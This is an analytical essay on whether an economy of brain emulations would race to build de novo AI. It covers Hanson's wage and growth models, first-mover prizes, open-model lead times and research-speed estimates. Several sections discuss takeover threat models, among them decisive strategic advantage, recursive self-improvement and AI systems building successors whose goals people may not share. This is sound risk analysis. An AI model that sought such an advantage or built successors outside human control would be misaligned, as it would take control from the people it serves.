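# Competitive pressure to build de novo AI in an economy of brain emulations

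## What is an emulation economy, and why might it build another kind of AI?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed route to artificial intelligence that copies a human brain instead of designing a mind. Technicians would scan one person's brain in enough detail to record its cells and the connections between them, then run a model of them on a computer. If the model of each cell were good enough, the program (an emulation, or "em") would talk, work and make mistakes much as that person does. Nobody would have to understand how the whole brain produces thought. The economist Robin Hanson has written about the idea since the 1990s. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) compared it to porting software. A programmer who knows the language can move a program to a new machine without knowing how it works.

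An emulation differs from a chatbot that imitates someone. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model picks up the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing, because it reproduces the inner workings that produced the diary.

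An emulation economy is one in which these programs do most of the work. Its members could try to build de novo AI, meaning AI that someone designs or trains rather than copies from a particular brain. Whether competition would push them to build it sooner depends on how such an economy works. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) describes one at book length. He assumes that emulations are cheap and applies textbook economics, physics and social science to work out what follows.

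This economy is strange mostly because its workers are files. A firm with spare hardware can copy a trained emulation, and the copy starts with all the original's memories and skills. The firm can also run an emulation faster. Hanson expects the cost of running one to rise in proportion to its speed, across speeds from about a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. Backups are cheap enough to make every five minutes of the emulation's own time, so an employer can train one worker hard, save it at its best, and start fresh copies from that point for as long as the job exists.

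### Why copying drives wages down

Hanson's 1994 example is a contract lawyer, herself an emulation, who has no strong feelings about whether there should be more of her. Someone offers to lend a copy the price of its hardware. She agrees if she expects the copy to earn enough, after repaying the loan, for a life worth having. Each new copy lowers lawyers' pay a little, and she keeps accepting such offers until pay falls to the least she would accept. Even if most other emulated lawyers refuse to copy themselves, one willing lawyer can fill the market. Many of the others lose their jobs even as the number of lawyers rises. Pay also falls this way, though more slowly, in trades in which no emulation has any training, since a copy can borrow to learn the trade.

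Speaking to Gizmodo, Hanson listed what the wage must still cover. In symbols:

wage = h + T/N + e

Here h is the cost of renting and running the hardware, T is the cost of training one emulation for the job, N is the number of trained copies that share that cost, and e is the extra amount needed to get two productive emulations to compete for the work. Suppose, with invented figures, that a year of hardware costs $10,000 and training costs $1 million. If 100,000 copies of the trained emulation each work for a year, training adds $10 to the cost of each copy. The wage then settles a little above $10,010, almost all of which covers hardware.

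An emulation's subsistence wage is the cost of its hardware and utilities. Hanson expects nearly all wages to lie within a factor of four of this level once about 1,000 scanned people are competing for jobs. An emulation on that pay need not feel hunger or pain, but it has little money left over.

Bryan Caplan, an economist and critic of Hanson's, accepted on Econlib that intelligent machines would vastly outnumber humans and earn only subsistence wages. The economists Trammell and Korinek are less sure what happens to wages when machines can make more machines. In their analysis, growth jumps and labour's share of income falls, but wages may rise or fall depending on returns to scale, natural resources and the direction of technical change. However, they are analysing human workers, who can't be copied. In Hanson's economy factories make the workers, so he can expect wages to take a larger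 share of world income even as each worker's wage falls. The more serious gap in Hanson's argument is the political assumption that nobody stops the copying. He grants that strong global coordination could stop it, but only with a level of surveillance that would be hard to manage.

### An economy that doubles every month

World output now doubles about every 15 years, but Hanson notes in his blog post *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* that factories can usually double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months. The bottleneck is people, because a second factory is little use without a second workforce, which takes decades to raise. Growth today therefore has to come mainly from innovation. Once factories can make workers too, the supply of people will no longer limit growth in this way.

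Growth theorists call the result an AK model. Output is A times K, where K is the stock of capital, now including the workers, and A is output per unit of capital. If owners reinvest a share s of output and capital wears out at rate d, then

growth rate = sA − d, and doubling time = 0.69 / growth rate.

With a fixed workforce, output per unit of capital falls as capital accumulates, which slows growth. If workers can be manufactured, output per unit of capital stays constant. Suppose capital produces output equal to its own value every month, owners reinvest three quarters of that output, and a twentieth of the capital wears out each month. The economy then grows at a rate of 0.7 per month and doubles in about a month. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson adds two effects. Computing gets cheaper faster than the economy grows, so the cost of making a worker falls at that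 faster pace, and heavier use of computers speeds up their improvement. He guessed that the first emulation might cost many billions of dollars, its first copy millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less.

His other argument is historical. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, modelled two million years of world output as a run of eras, each with its own steady doubling time. His preferred fit looks like this:

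| Era | Doubling time | Doublings of output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years in the fitted long run; about 15 at present | more than 9.2 |
| Next, if the jump is of similar size | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | not known |

The forecast's decimals imply more precision than the data support. The series has 54 points, and the early ones are based on guesses about ancient populations. The forecast also depends heavily on the choice of curve. A plain sum of exponentials fits nearly as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent against 1.7, and gives a next doubling time of 0.05 to 4 years.

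Other estimates of how fast an automated economy could grow are lower. *The Industrial Explosion*, an essay on automated industry, estimates that robot factories could copy themselves in about a year with present physical technology. Hanson's own formal model, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, is meant to give conservative estimates, and in one version output grows by around 40 percent a year, doubling in about two years. Monthly doubling is therefore better read as the fast end of a range. Even the slow end is about seven times as fast as the world economy has grown so far.

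Earlier eras each went through roughly ten doublings of output. If an emulation economy does the same, and each doubling takes about a month, output would grow a thousandfold and the era would end in a year or two. Hanson said in MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016) that after that "something else may happen, I know not what".

The era would last a year or two in calendar time, but Hanson expects the typical emulation to run at about 1,000 times human speed, so it would experience a month as 83 years and the whole era as one or two thousand years. The economy would therefore seem to its inhabitants to grow slowly. Running an emulation faster raises its cost in proportion, so its thinking is done sooner but is no cheaper, and Hanson calls it a myth that fast minds would greatly raise growth. Faster minds also don't speed up physical processes, so an engineer running at 1,000 times human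 speed would experience a month's wait for a new chip plant as a lifetime. Ordinary humans would instead struggle to keep up, because the economy would grow to 64 times its size in the six months a parliament might need to pass a law.

### The competitors and the second transition

The competitors in this economy would be firms, clans and states. Hanson expects the firms that hire emulations to be larger and better managed than today's, with lower markups. A clan consists of all the copies descended from one scanned person. Hanson expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans, which would borrow, bargain, vote and answer for their members' crimes as units, and would buy stakes in the firms that employ them. The researcher Carl Shulman has described a more tightly unified clan, the superorganism, whose members accept deletion for the group's aims. States would often be city-states,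 because emulations gain so much from concentrating in a few cities.

Any of them might want something better than an emulation. An emulation copies an evolved brain, and Hanson assumes that engineers could make only a limited set of tweaks to it. De novo AI need not have the brain's limits. Hanson guessed that research on it would be less than halfway to human level when emulations arrived. In a talk also titled *The Age of Em*, he had estimated that reaching human level would take two to four centuries in total at the old pace. The remaining work would then fall to an economy that could run as many cheap, fast researchers as it had hardware for.

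If they succeeded, the world would go through a second transition, from an economy of emulations to one dominated by de novo AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed this in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Whole brain emulation*, an 80,000 Hours profile that draws on the book, warns that emulations may be less capable than other forms of AI, so someone may build those other forms anyway, and humanity would then face two dangerous transitions instead of one.

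Sandberg (2011), in *Organizations to "Speed Up" the Creation of AGI?*, a mailing-list post, reduced the comparison to four probabilities. Let P1 be the chance of surviving the arrival of de novo AI if it comes first, and P2 the chance of then surviving the arrival of emulation. Let P3 be the chance of surviving emulation if that comes first, and P4 the chance of then surviving de novo AI. Emulation first is the safer order only if

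P3 × P4 > P1 × P2.

Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reported that most colleagues there took P2 to be fairly high, because a friendly superintelligence would help with whatever came next. Emulations offer less help with P4, because they add a great deal of brain power but are not superintelligent. With invented values of 0.7 for P1, 0.95 for P2 and 0.9 for P3, the emulation-first order is better only if P4 is above 0.74. The emulation economy would therefore have to handle de novo AI somewhat better than a world without emulations does. Sandberg favoured speeding up emulation, but after a month's work on the question he conceded that the arguments that it reduces risk were not much stronger than the arguments that it increases risk.

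P4 depends partly on haste. A race among firms, clans and states would lower P4, while an economy whose members had their own reasons to be careful would raise it. Timing also matters, because if the second transition follows the first by a year or two, human institutions will have had almost no time to recover in between.

### Where the two technologies stand

The scenario is now counterfactual because, as of late 2026, de novo AI is far ahead of brain emulation and will very probably reach human level first.

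Zanichelli and colleagues found that no one had recorded the activity of a whole brain, neuron by neuron, in any animal. The best attempt on the worm *C. elegans* captured about half of its roughly 300 neurons. Complete wiring diagrams exist for the worm and the fruit fly. The largest piece of human brain mapped at that resolution is about a cubic millimetre, and reviewers have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation. Since then, the company Eon Systems has shown a simulated fly, driven by a copy of 139,255 neurons, that walks and grooms itself. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), a company blog post, the simulated fly cannot form a memory. An emulation that cannot learn would be of little use as a worker in Hanson's labour market.

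In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain. Max Schons, who led the 2025 report, writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the model needed 14,000 graphics chips, ran at 1/120 of natural speed and covered about five minutes of brain time, with wiring extrapolated from a coarse MRI scan. He thinks an accurate model of a fly-sized brain could take three to eight years and a first human emulation could come by the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, though the human date could be off by a further 20 to 50 years. He also expects the first emulations to be generic, pieced together from many brains. That would further delay the economic effects, because the argument about wages depends on copying someone who is already good at a job.

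Emulations would also be expensive to run. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that one human emulation at normal speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 top-end AI chips (Nvidia H100s or equivalent). At an assumed two dollars per chip-hour, an emulation on 20,000 chips would have to earn $40,000 an hour to cover its running costs. That cost would have to fall roughly a thousandfold before emulations put anyone out of work.

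The memo's author estimates that emulation probably receives funding in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, compared with the hundreds of billions going to AI. The author expects human-level AI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. A trained AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, could already help draft the memo, while the most advanced emulation of a whole animal that the memo could cite was a worm that moves but does not learn.

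The question is still worth asking because the workers, managers and rulers in an emulation economy are nearly all copies of people. They have human motives, and de novo AI threatens their jobs and their lives. Predictions that AI developers will race, or that AI systems will build their own successors too quickly, often mix competitive pressure with the possibility that the systems have goals people don't share. If emulations would still rush to build de novo AI, then competition alone is enough to cause the rush. The answer also bears on whether anyone should fund emulation as a safer route to advanced AI, which was Schons's main motive when he began researching the subject. He now says he is less certain that it would help, given how fast AI has moved.

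## What would a competitor gain by building de novo AI first?

Suppose a firm in the emulation economy writes software that can do a bookkeeper's job. Emulated bookkeepers earn roughly what it costs to run them, so customers pay little more than the price of the hardware. The firm can undercut the emulations only if its software needs less hardware than they do.

Let c be the yearly cost of running one emulation, which is also its wage, and let r be the fraction of that hardware the software needs to do the same work. If the firm charges just under the going wage,

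profit per job = c − rc = (1 − r)c.

Software that runs on a tenth of the hardware therefore earns about nine tenths of the wage. This lasts until rivals copy it. Competition then pushes the price down towards rc, and customers get the saving. If the firm takes over n jobs, stays ahead for T years and spends D on development, then

prize = n × (1 − r)c × T − D.

If the hardware for each emulation costs $10,000 a year (an invented figure), a program that replaces a million emulations at a tenth of that cost (r = 0.1) would earn $750 million in a month, before development costs. This assumes that no competitor matches the program during that month.

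Cheaper chips don't improve the firm's position, because they lower c for both the emulation and the software. Today cheaper chips do help, because human wages don't fall with the price of chips. Hanson likewise argues that artificial software has had a growing hardware advantage over human brains and would lose it once brains ran on the same machines.

The value of a low r also depends on whether the firm can get more hardware. If it can rent as much as it likes, going from r = 0.1 to r = 0.001 adds only about a tenth to the profit on each job. If hardware is scarce, the profit on each machine matters more, and that keeps rising:

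| Hardware needed, relative to an emulation (r) | Profit per job | Jobs done on one emulation's hardware | Profit from that hardware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 0.05c | 1.05 | 0.05c |
| 0.5 | 0.5c | 2 | 1c |
| 0.1 | 0.9c | 10 | 9c |
| 0.001 | 0.999c | 1,000 | 999c |

Even the advantage in the top row may be enough for software to replace every emulation in an occupation. Shulman (2008) pointed out in *"Evicting" Brain Emulations* that a slightly more productive emulation can outbid the others for hardware until it has replaced them all. The same would be true of software. A program at r = 0.95 can pay about 5 percent more rent than an emulation in the same job, and the emulation has no savings to match the offer.

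### How much hardware does an emulation need?

The first emulations would leave a lot of room for savings. The 2026 estimate puts the running cost of each emulation at $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, based on 10,000 to 40,000 chips. Hardware must become 100 to 400 times cheaper before an emulation can undercut a senior professional who costs $200 an hour, and 500 to 2,000 times cheaper before it can undercut a worker who costs $40 an hour.

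Zanichelli and colleagues report that the peak speed of computing hardware has tripled every two years, while memory bandwidth has grown only 1.6-fold in the same interval. If the cost of an emulation fell at the first rate, a thousandfold drop would take about 13 years. At the second rate, it would take about 29. These trends measure performance, not price, so they give only a rough idea. The slower one is probably the better guide, because memory is the limiting factor in the 2026 estimate and most of the chips are needed to hold the state of the synapses.

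Zanichelli and colleagues give no hourly price, but they estimate the hardware needed for a moderately detailed model, in which each neuron has five compartments and each synapse strengthens or weakens briefly with use. Running a human brain at that level would take a cluster close in capability to xAI's Colossus, which they describe as having 100,000 H100s. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost $200,000 an hour. The 2026 estimate starts from the same model but is lower because it updates synapses only when a neuron fires and stores numbers at lower precision. The low end of its range also relies on deleting weak synapses. The 2026 estimate does include long-term learning, which Zanichelli and colleagues leave out.

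The two figures are within a factor of ten of each other, but both depend on the same guess about how much biological detail matters. Zanichelli and colleagues call the requirements "radically uncertain" and cite a 2008 range of 10^15 to 10^30 operations per second. If simulating each neuron requires hundreds of compartments, both figures are far too low.

As a partial check, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, simulated 86 billion simple neurons and 100 trillion synapses on a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The whole-brain model needed at least 4,608 of the machine's nodes, which together have about 2.7 petabytes of memory, the same as 33,000 H100s. That falls inside the 2026 range. On 18,432 nodes, the simulation sustained only about 1 percent of the hardware's peak arithmetic speed, which fits the view that arithmetic is not the main constraint. However, CerebroSim's synapses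 are random and never change, so the program can save memory by regenerating them from a seed when it needs them. An emulation would have to store its synapses, because they hold a particular person's memories.

Now suppose hardware has become a thousand times cheaper and an emulation costs $40 an hour. A current frontier AI model needs perhaps 8 to 16 chips per running copy. The 20,000 chips that run one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of the model, at two or three cents an hour each. For any task the model can do, r is below one thousandth.

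Hanson expects cheap emulations to take back many of the jobs that humans will by then have lost to computers. They could do so where artificial software was expensive to write or maintain, but not where a general model already did the work on a thousandth of the hardware an emulation would need. A competitor would therefore gain from new de novo AI mostly in work that existing AI still did badly.

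Emulations would also become more efficient, which would raise r. In *Emulations Go Foom*, Hanson (2008) expected developers to find several orders of magnitude of savings fairly easily by cutting corners in the simulation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist then debating Hanson on their shared blog, replied that nobody could shrink a mind a thousandfold without understanding it well enough to write de novo AI. If he was right, the engineers making emulations more efficient would also be learning how to build de novo AI that could replace them.

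Hanson answered that the first emulations would probably contain far more detail than they needed, so much of the saving would come from leaving some of it out. There seems to be plenty to leave out. Joseph Carlsmith's central estimate in 2020 was that 10^15 operations per second would be enough to match the brain's cognitive work, 300 to 1,000 times less than the computing load in the 2026 estimate. But matching the brain's work is easier than preserving a particular person, and a developer of de novo AI only has to do the first.

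### Why Hanson expects many small prizes

Hanson doubts that any one developer would take over a large number of jobs at once. He argues that a new technology largely replaces an old one when its average advantage is large compared with how much that advantage varies between uses. For example, asphalt now carries most traffic that once ran on gravel, but people with cars still walk. Mental work varies enormously, as do the programs and people who might do it, so he expects software to beat emulations at some tasks long before others.

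He also thinks brains are unusually well integrated. Engineers build software from separate modules, which makes it quicker to write, but the software also decays faster as its surroundings change. He argues that, for a long time, matching a brain at what brains do best would take unrealistically large investments.

In the formula, this means a high D and a low n. Software at r = 0.1 saves $9,000 a year on each $10,000 job. If it costs $90 million to write and goes out of date after a year, it has to replace 10,000 emulations to break even. Emulations would keep the jobs in smaller occupations, however inefficient they were. A general AI would avoid this limit because it could spread one development cost over thousands of occupations.

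Hanson's argument therefore needs a further claim, that no single team will invent general AI. He thinks the idea that one team might do so is crazy, though not impossible. His main reason is that innovation is rarely "lumpy". Most of its value usually comes from many small improvements rather than a few big ones. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he adds that academic progress, measured by citations, isn't lumpy in any field. If machine learning were an exception, a few papers should receive an unusually large share of its citations.

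That is a weak test because citations measure how much attention a paper gets, and a run of modest papers can add up to a sudden change in what a machine can do. The broader historical evidence is better. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* found that single advances worth more than about ten years of earlier progress are rare. It found the arguments for treating general AI as an exception uncompelling, but "not decisively so".

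Hanson became confident enough in this reasoning to raise his estimate of the chance that *The Age of Em* would be a useful guide to some real future period, from at least 5 percent in the book to 80 percent later. He thought the book would remain relevant even if emulations earned only a tenth of world income. The 80 percent estimate is hard to defend now that trained AI is so far ahead of emulation, but the argument about what happens once emulations exist doesn't depend on which technology comes first.

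### The case for a decisive first system

Hanson argued in a debate with Yudkowsky at a private event that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would not quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first farmers or industrialists did (Hanson 2011, *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*).

Bostrom's case that they might rests on a simple ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

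Optimisation power is the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve further. At first the effort comes from outside, but past a "crossover" point most of it comes from the system itself, so each improvement adds to the effort behind the next. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to this part of Bostrom's book, reports his conclusion that a fast or medium-speed takeoff is likely and a slow one possible. The guide's author doubts that the argument works. It is weakest on recalcitrance, because the feedback dies away if each improvement is enough harder than the last.

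Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, uses the first nuclear reactor to show how small steps can lead to a jump. Enrico Fermi's team stacked similar layers of uranium and graphite. The outcome depended on k, the average number of new fissions that each fission caused. The reaction would have died out with k at 0.9994, but at 1.0006 it doubled every two minutes. An innovation made of small pieces can therefore have an abrupt result, which is a fair reply to Hanson's evidence from citations. Yudkowsky concedes that the comparison is loose, because a programmer can't apply the same improvement twice the way a physicist can add another brick.

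Shulman put the feedback into an equation. He was writing about the first team to have cheap emulations, but the same equation fits the first team to have cheap AI researchers. In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (Shulman, 2008), s is the number of researcher-years already spent on the design, h is the team's hardware, and e is the number of researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then

ds/dt = h × e(s).

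He argued that only a very particular relation between e and s would give steady doubling, and that ten times as much hardware would set off an explosion. The second claim is too strong, because extra hardware speeds up progress but doesn't determine whether it explodes. Suppose e is proportional to s raised to some power b. If b is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, however much hardware the team has. If b is exactly 1, progress doubles at a steady pace, and ten times the hardware makes that pace ten times faster. Growth explodes only if b is above 1, and nobody has measured b for a system of this kind.

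Even without an explosion, the leader might keep pulling ahead because its researchers are cheaper than anyone else's. Hanson called this a basic economic confusion, because a firm that uses its AI for research gives up the wage the AI would have earned elsewhere. His objection holds if hardware is fixed, since a machine that does research can't also do bookkeeping. But if the firm can rent more hardware, it can run one copy for research and another for sale, and the research copy costs it only rc. A rival that still uses emulations pays c, so at r = 0.1 the leader gets ten times as much research for its money.

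Shulman added that the leader might not sell at all. A design is worth far more while nobody else has it, and selling it widely makes theft more likely. A leader that keeps its design secret gives up some income now in exchange for a larger T.

### What each view does to the incentive

If Hanson is right, finishing sooner is worth only a modest amount. A firm that will replace a million emulations at r = 0.1 gains about $25 million for each day sooner it finishes, so it will pay up to that much to save a day. If a rival finishes first, the firm loses one market and can move on to another. Automation would then advance steadily, one occupation after another, as each became worth the cost of development.

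Finishing sooner is worth far more if the first general system decides who controls the economy. Suppose two evenly matched teams are competing in an economy of ten billion emulations, each earning $10,000 a year, and control is worth just one year of those wages, or $100 trillion. If finishing a day sooner raises a team's chance of winning from 50 to 51 percent, that day is worth $1 trillion, about 40,000 times as much as in the first case. Staying out of the race is also dangerous, because the loser might end up with nothing.

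Competitors will race if they believe the winner will take everything, whether or not it will. In the comments on *Emulations Go Foom*, Hanson complained that people who expect a total war are apt to start one. Shulman answered that when a winner-take-all technology is approaching, the choice is between treaties backed by inspection and trusting the motives of whoever leads. Hanson replied that cheap minds are no more winner-take-all than most other technologies that lower costs.

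### How long have AI developers kept their leads?

The spread of real AI gives some evidence on T. One measure is how long open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, take to match the best models that companies keep to themselves. SemiAnalysis found that open-weight models didn't catch up with GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024. They took less time to catch up with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek roughly matched it that December, with a composite score of 94.1 against 95.5.

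Estimates of the gap since then vary with the test. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its index of general capability. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. The private figure is probably more trustworthy, because developers can't tune their models to questions they haven't seen. *What comes next with open models* gives a wider range of 6 to 18 months over the field's whole history.

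These figures support Hanson's view of competitive leads. Developers with much smaller budgets have repeatedly reached the frontier within months, and no company has turned an early lead into sole control. But Hanson also expected general ability to build up slowly from many specialised tools, and the evidence so far contradicts this. A single trained model now writes code, translates and drafts contracts, so one development effort covers many occupations.

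That combination makes it profitable to hurry even if the first system is not decisive. Suppose that a general model could take over three billion of the ten billion jobs at r = 0.1, and that rivals needed four months to match it. By the formula, the lead would be worth $9 trillion. This is an upper limit, because companies that sell their models usually catch up sooner than open-weight developers do, and dismissing three billion emulations would free so much hardware that rents and wages would fall. But even a hundredth of that amount, $90 billion, would pay for a very large research programme.

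Present-day leads may also be a poor guide to later ones. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training their models directly on user feedback. A company with more users would then improve its models faster and attract even more users. People also still directed most AI research in the years these comparisons cover, so the comparisons offer little evidence of what happens when the leader's own product does the research.

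Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argues that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years could be enough to dominate the world even if progress is continuous and many projects take part. When technology advances 10 to 100 times faster than before, a lead of the same length gives a much larger advantage in capability. The argument fails if leaks also speed up tenfold, which might happen in an emulation economy because the engineers who copy a rival's design could run as fast as those who invented it.

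## How much sooner would de novo AI arrive?

How long emulations would last before de novo AI replaced them depends on how much research is left when they arrive and how quickly they finish it. Hanson estimated this in *Researcher Returns Diminish*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He was replying to readers who thought the age of emulations would be too short to be worth a book, because de novo AI would follow the first emulations within hours.

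### Hanson's count of doublings

Hanson measures progress in doublings of the economy rather than in years. He treats economic growth as a rough index of innovation across all fields, because the economy now grows mainly through innovation. If AI research keeps its usual pace relative to other fields, faster economic growth brings de novo AI in fewer years but after the same number of doublings.

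The middle of his two-to-four-century estimate for AI is three centuries, or 20 economic doublings at 15 years each. If emulations arrive halfway through that period, 10 doublings remain, and an economy that doubles every month would complete them in ten months. Without emulations, the same progress would take 150 years.

He then considers two adjustments, which fit into one formula:

time left = N × (c / g) × doubling time

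N is the number of doublings of innovation remaining, c is the number of times output doubles for each of these doublings, and g is the pace of AI research relative to innovation in general. In the basic case, N is 10, and c and g are both 1.

Emulations might raise g, because researchers could inspect brain circuits and experiment with variations. Hanson doubts that this would double the pace, since programmers learn little from reading other people's tangled code. If it did, five doublings would remain. Some growth will come from making more emulations, which involves no innovation and so lengthens the era. If that accounts for half of growth, c is 2 and the era lasts 20 doublings. Hanson reckons that each doubling gives the typical emulation at least a century of subjective time, so even five doublings would give it at least five centuries.

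The AK model suggests that c should be well above 2, because output in that model can double every month without innovation. If innovation supplied only a tenth of growth, ten doublings of innovation would take 100 doublings of output, or more than eight years. But 100 doublings would multiply output by 10^30, which is not possible. The economy would run out of room for more copies, and growth would slow to whatever pace innovation allowed. So monthly doubling of output is a poor guide to the pace of AI research.

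Recent evidence also counts against the assumption that AI research advances at the same pace as other fields. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham et al., 2026) estimates that better algorithms cut the training compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Efficiency therefore doubled about nine and a half times while the world economy completed roughly half a doubling. These figures don't justify setting g at 20, because efficiency is not the same as progress towards human-level ability. But they do show that one field can advance much faster than the rest when it receives enough money and talent, and the chance to replace every emulation in an occupation would attract both.

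### A million researchers and a tenth of a second

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon argued that the second transition would be quick because "if human researchers can design AGI, simulated humans can design AGI faster". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means de novo AI at or above human level.) She concluded that emulation is not a stable state and ends in either AGI or a lasting halt to research.

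The argument is hard to dispute, but it shows only that de novo AI would arrive sooner, not how much sooner. Salamon offers a reason to think that less than half the work would remain. Emulation needs better hardware, better brain imaging and better computational neuroscience, and all three also help people trying to build brain-like AI.

The objection that Hanson quotes has numbers in it. Once emulations are cheap, someone could put a million of them to work on de novo AI, each 100 times as good as the average researcher and each running at a million times human speed. Until then the field has had about a thousand average researchers at a time. The speed-up would be

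(1,000,000 × 100 × 1,000,000) / 1,000 = 10^11.

Three centuries is about 9.5 billion seconds, so the work would take a tenth of a second.

One of Hanson's four replies is that the figure of 100 is much too high. Some researchers do publish far more than others, but partly because they were lucky or picked a fruitful area, so copies of a star researcher would not all do as well on other problems. This is a fair point, but the factor of 100 is a small part of the calculation. Removing it lengthens the work from a tenth of a second to ten seconds.

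He also points out that fast emulations could speed up any field that doesn't depend on slow physical processes, so AI research would speed up only modestly more than other fields. This supports his argument that a lot would happen during the era, because the rest of the economy would change quickly too. But it doesn't delay de novo AI, and a firm that fears its rivals cares about how soon de novo AI arrives.

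His third reply is that research has diminishing returns. Where people have measured how progress depends on the number of researchers, he says, it grows more like the square root of that number than in proportion to it, so four times as many researchers make twice as much progress. The square root of 10^11 is about 316,000, which would shorten three centuries of work to a little over eight hours. Without the factor of 100 for quality, the work would take three and a half days. So even with Hanson's own estimate of diminishing returns, the era would not last many months.

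He adds that most innovation doesn't come from formal research. If it did, the world would be investing far too little in research, and countries that spent more on it would grow much faster, which they don't. This evidence is fairly weak. Countries can use each other's discoveries, so national spending and national growth would be only loosely related even if research were very productive. Inventors also capture only part of the value they create, so it wouldn't be surprising if the world did invest too little. And the point about informal innovation fits farming or retail better than AI, where a handful of laboratories with large research staffs have produced the leading systems.

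The last and most important consideration is how much hardware the team would need. An emulation at a million times human speed needs at least a million times the hardware, so the team in the objection would need at least as much hardware as a trillion emulations at human speed. Suppose the whole economy has enough hardware for ten billion emulations at human speed. The team would then need at least 100 times the hardware that exists. For the team to use only 1 percent of the hardware, the economy would have to grow 10,000-fold, which takes a little over 13 doublings. By Hanson's basic count, de novo AI would have arrived three months before the economy grew that large.

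### More researchers or faster ones

Nobody needs to spend that much, however. The table below shows how long smaller teams would take to finish the 150 years of work that remain in Hanson's example. It leaves out the claim about quality and still uses the old field of a thousand researchers as the baseline. The workforce is again ten billion emulations at human speed.

| Team | Share of all hardware | Square root of numbers and speed together | Square root of numbers, full credit for speed |
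| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 at 1,000 times human speed | 0.01% | 4.7 years | 55 days |
| 10,000 at 1,000 times | 0.1% | 1.5 years | 17 days |
| 100,000 at 1,000 times | 1% | 5.7 months | 5.5 days |
| 100 million at human speed | 1% | 5.7 months | 5.7 months |
| 1 million at 1 million times | 100 times the total | 1.7 days | 2.5 minutes |

The two columns of times differ because Hanson treats researchers' speed like their number. He writes that doubling either falls equally short of doubling useful innovation. But the usual reason for diminishing returns from adding researchers is that people who work at the same time duplicate each other's work and can't build on results that don't exist yet. One person who works a thousand times as long has neither problem. If a square root describes this crowding, it should apply only to the number of researchers, and output should rise in proportion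 to speed unless the researcher has to wait for something else.

This greatly changes what a firm would pay. At the invented price of $10,000 a year for each emulation at human speed, the team of 10,000 costs $100 billion a year. The project would cost less than $5 billion if speed counts in full and $150 billion if it doesn't. The higher figure is more than the $90 billion that a four-month lead would be worth on a very cautious estimate.

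Finishing sooner also costs more if the square root applies to speed as well as headcount. Halving the time then takes a team four times as large, which doubles the total bill. If speed counts in full, a firm can halve the time by running the same people twice as fast for the same total bill, so it has no financial reason to go slowly.

### If each step is harder than the last

All of these sums assume that what remains is 150 years of work for a thousand people. That may be far too little. Hanson observes that economies have grown steadily even though richer ones have more to spend on research, and he suggests that researchers pick the low-hanging fruit first. Suppose AI research has to double its effort with every doubling of the economy just to keep up a steady pace. Over ten doublings of 15 years each, the total comes to

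(15 / 0.69) × (2^10 − 1) ≈ 22,000

years of work at the starting level of effort, instead of 150.

On this assumption, a huge early effort gains much less. If research effort doubles every month along with the rest of the economy and starts at 180 times the old level, the work takes ten months, which happens to be Hanson's figure. Starting at 1,000 times the old level cuts that to seven and a half months, and starting at 100,000 times cuts it to a month and a half. The results are the same whether the extra effort comes from more researchers or faster ones.

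In this form, diminishing returns support Hanson better than the square root does, because they lengthen hours to months. But they don't give him the full ten. If the field had a thousand people, 180 times the old effort would be 180,000 emulations at human speed, fewer than one in 50,000 of the workforce. It would be odd for an economy to devote so little to a technology that threatened to replace the rest of it. The share would be larger if the field had grown well beyond a thousand by then, as it already has.

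Cunningham and colleagues give an exact condition for progress to accelerate on its own. With the amount of research labour held fixed, progress accelerates if a 1 percent rise in algorithmic efficiency raises the rate at which efficiency increases by more than 1 percent. In Shulman's equation for researchers who improve their own design, this threshold is b = 1.

It is uncertain how AI research compares with that threshold. In an essay for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill ask how much AI progress would accelerate if a million AIs, each better than the best human researchers, worked on it. Their question is close to the objection Hanson was answering. They conclude that the whole debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and recommend experiments to get better evidence.

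### Waiting for experiments

Running emulated researchers faster speeds up AI research by the same factor only if they never have to wait. Hanson grants that physical processes don't limit AI research very much, which is right compared with drug trials or chip factories. But AI researchers test their ideas by training models, and running the researchers faster doesn't speed up the chips. Salamon makes this point when she says that computers would seem slower to an emulation.

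If w is the share of a project's time that goes on waiting for computers, and s is how much faster the researchers think, then

new time = old time × (w + (1 − w) / s).

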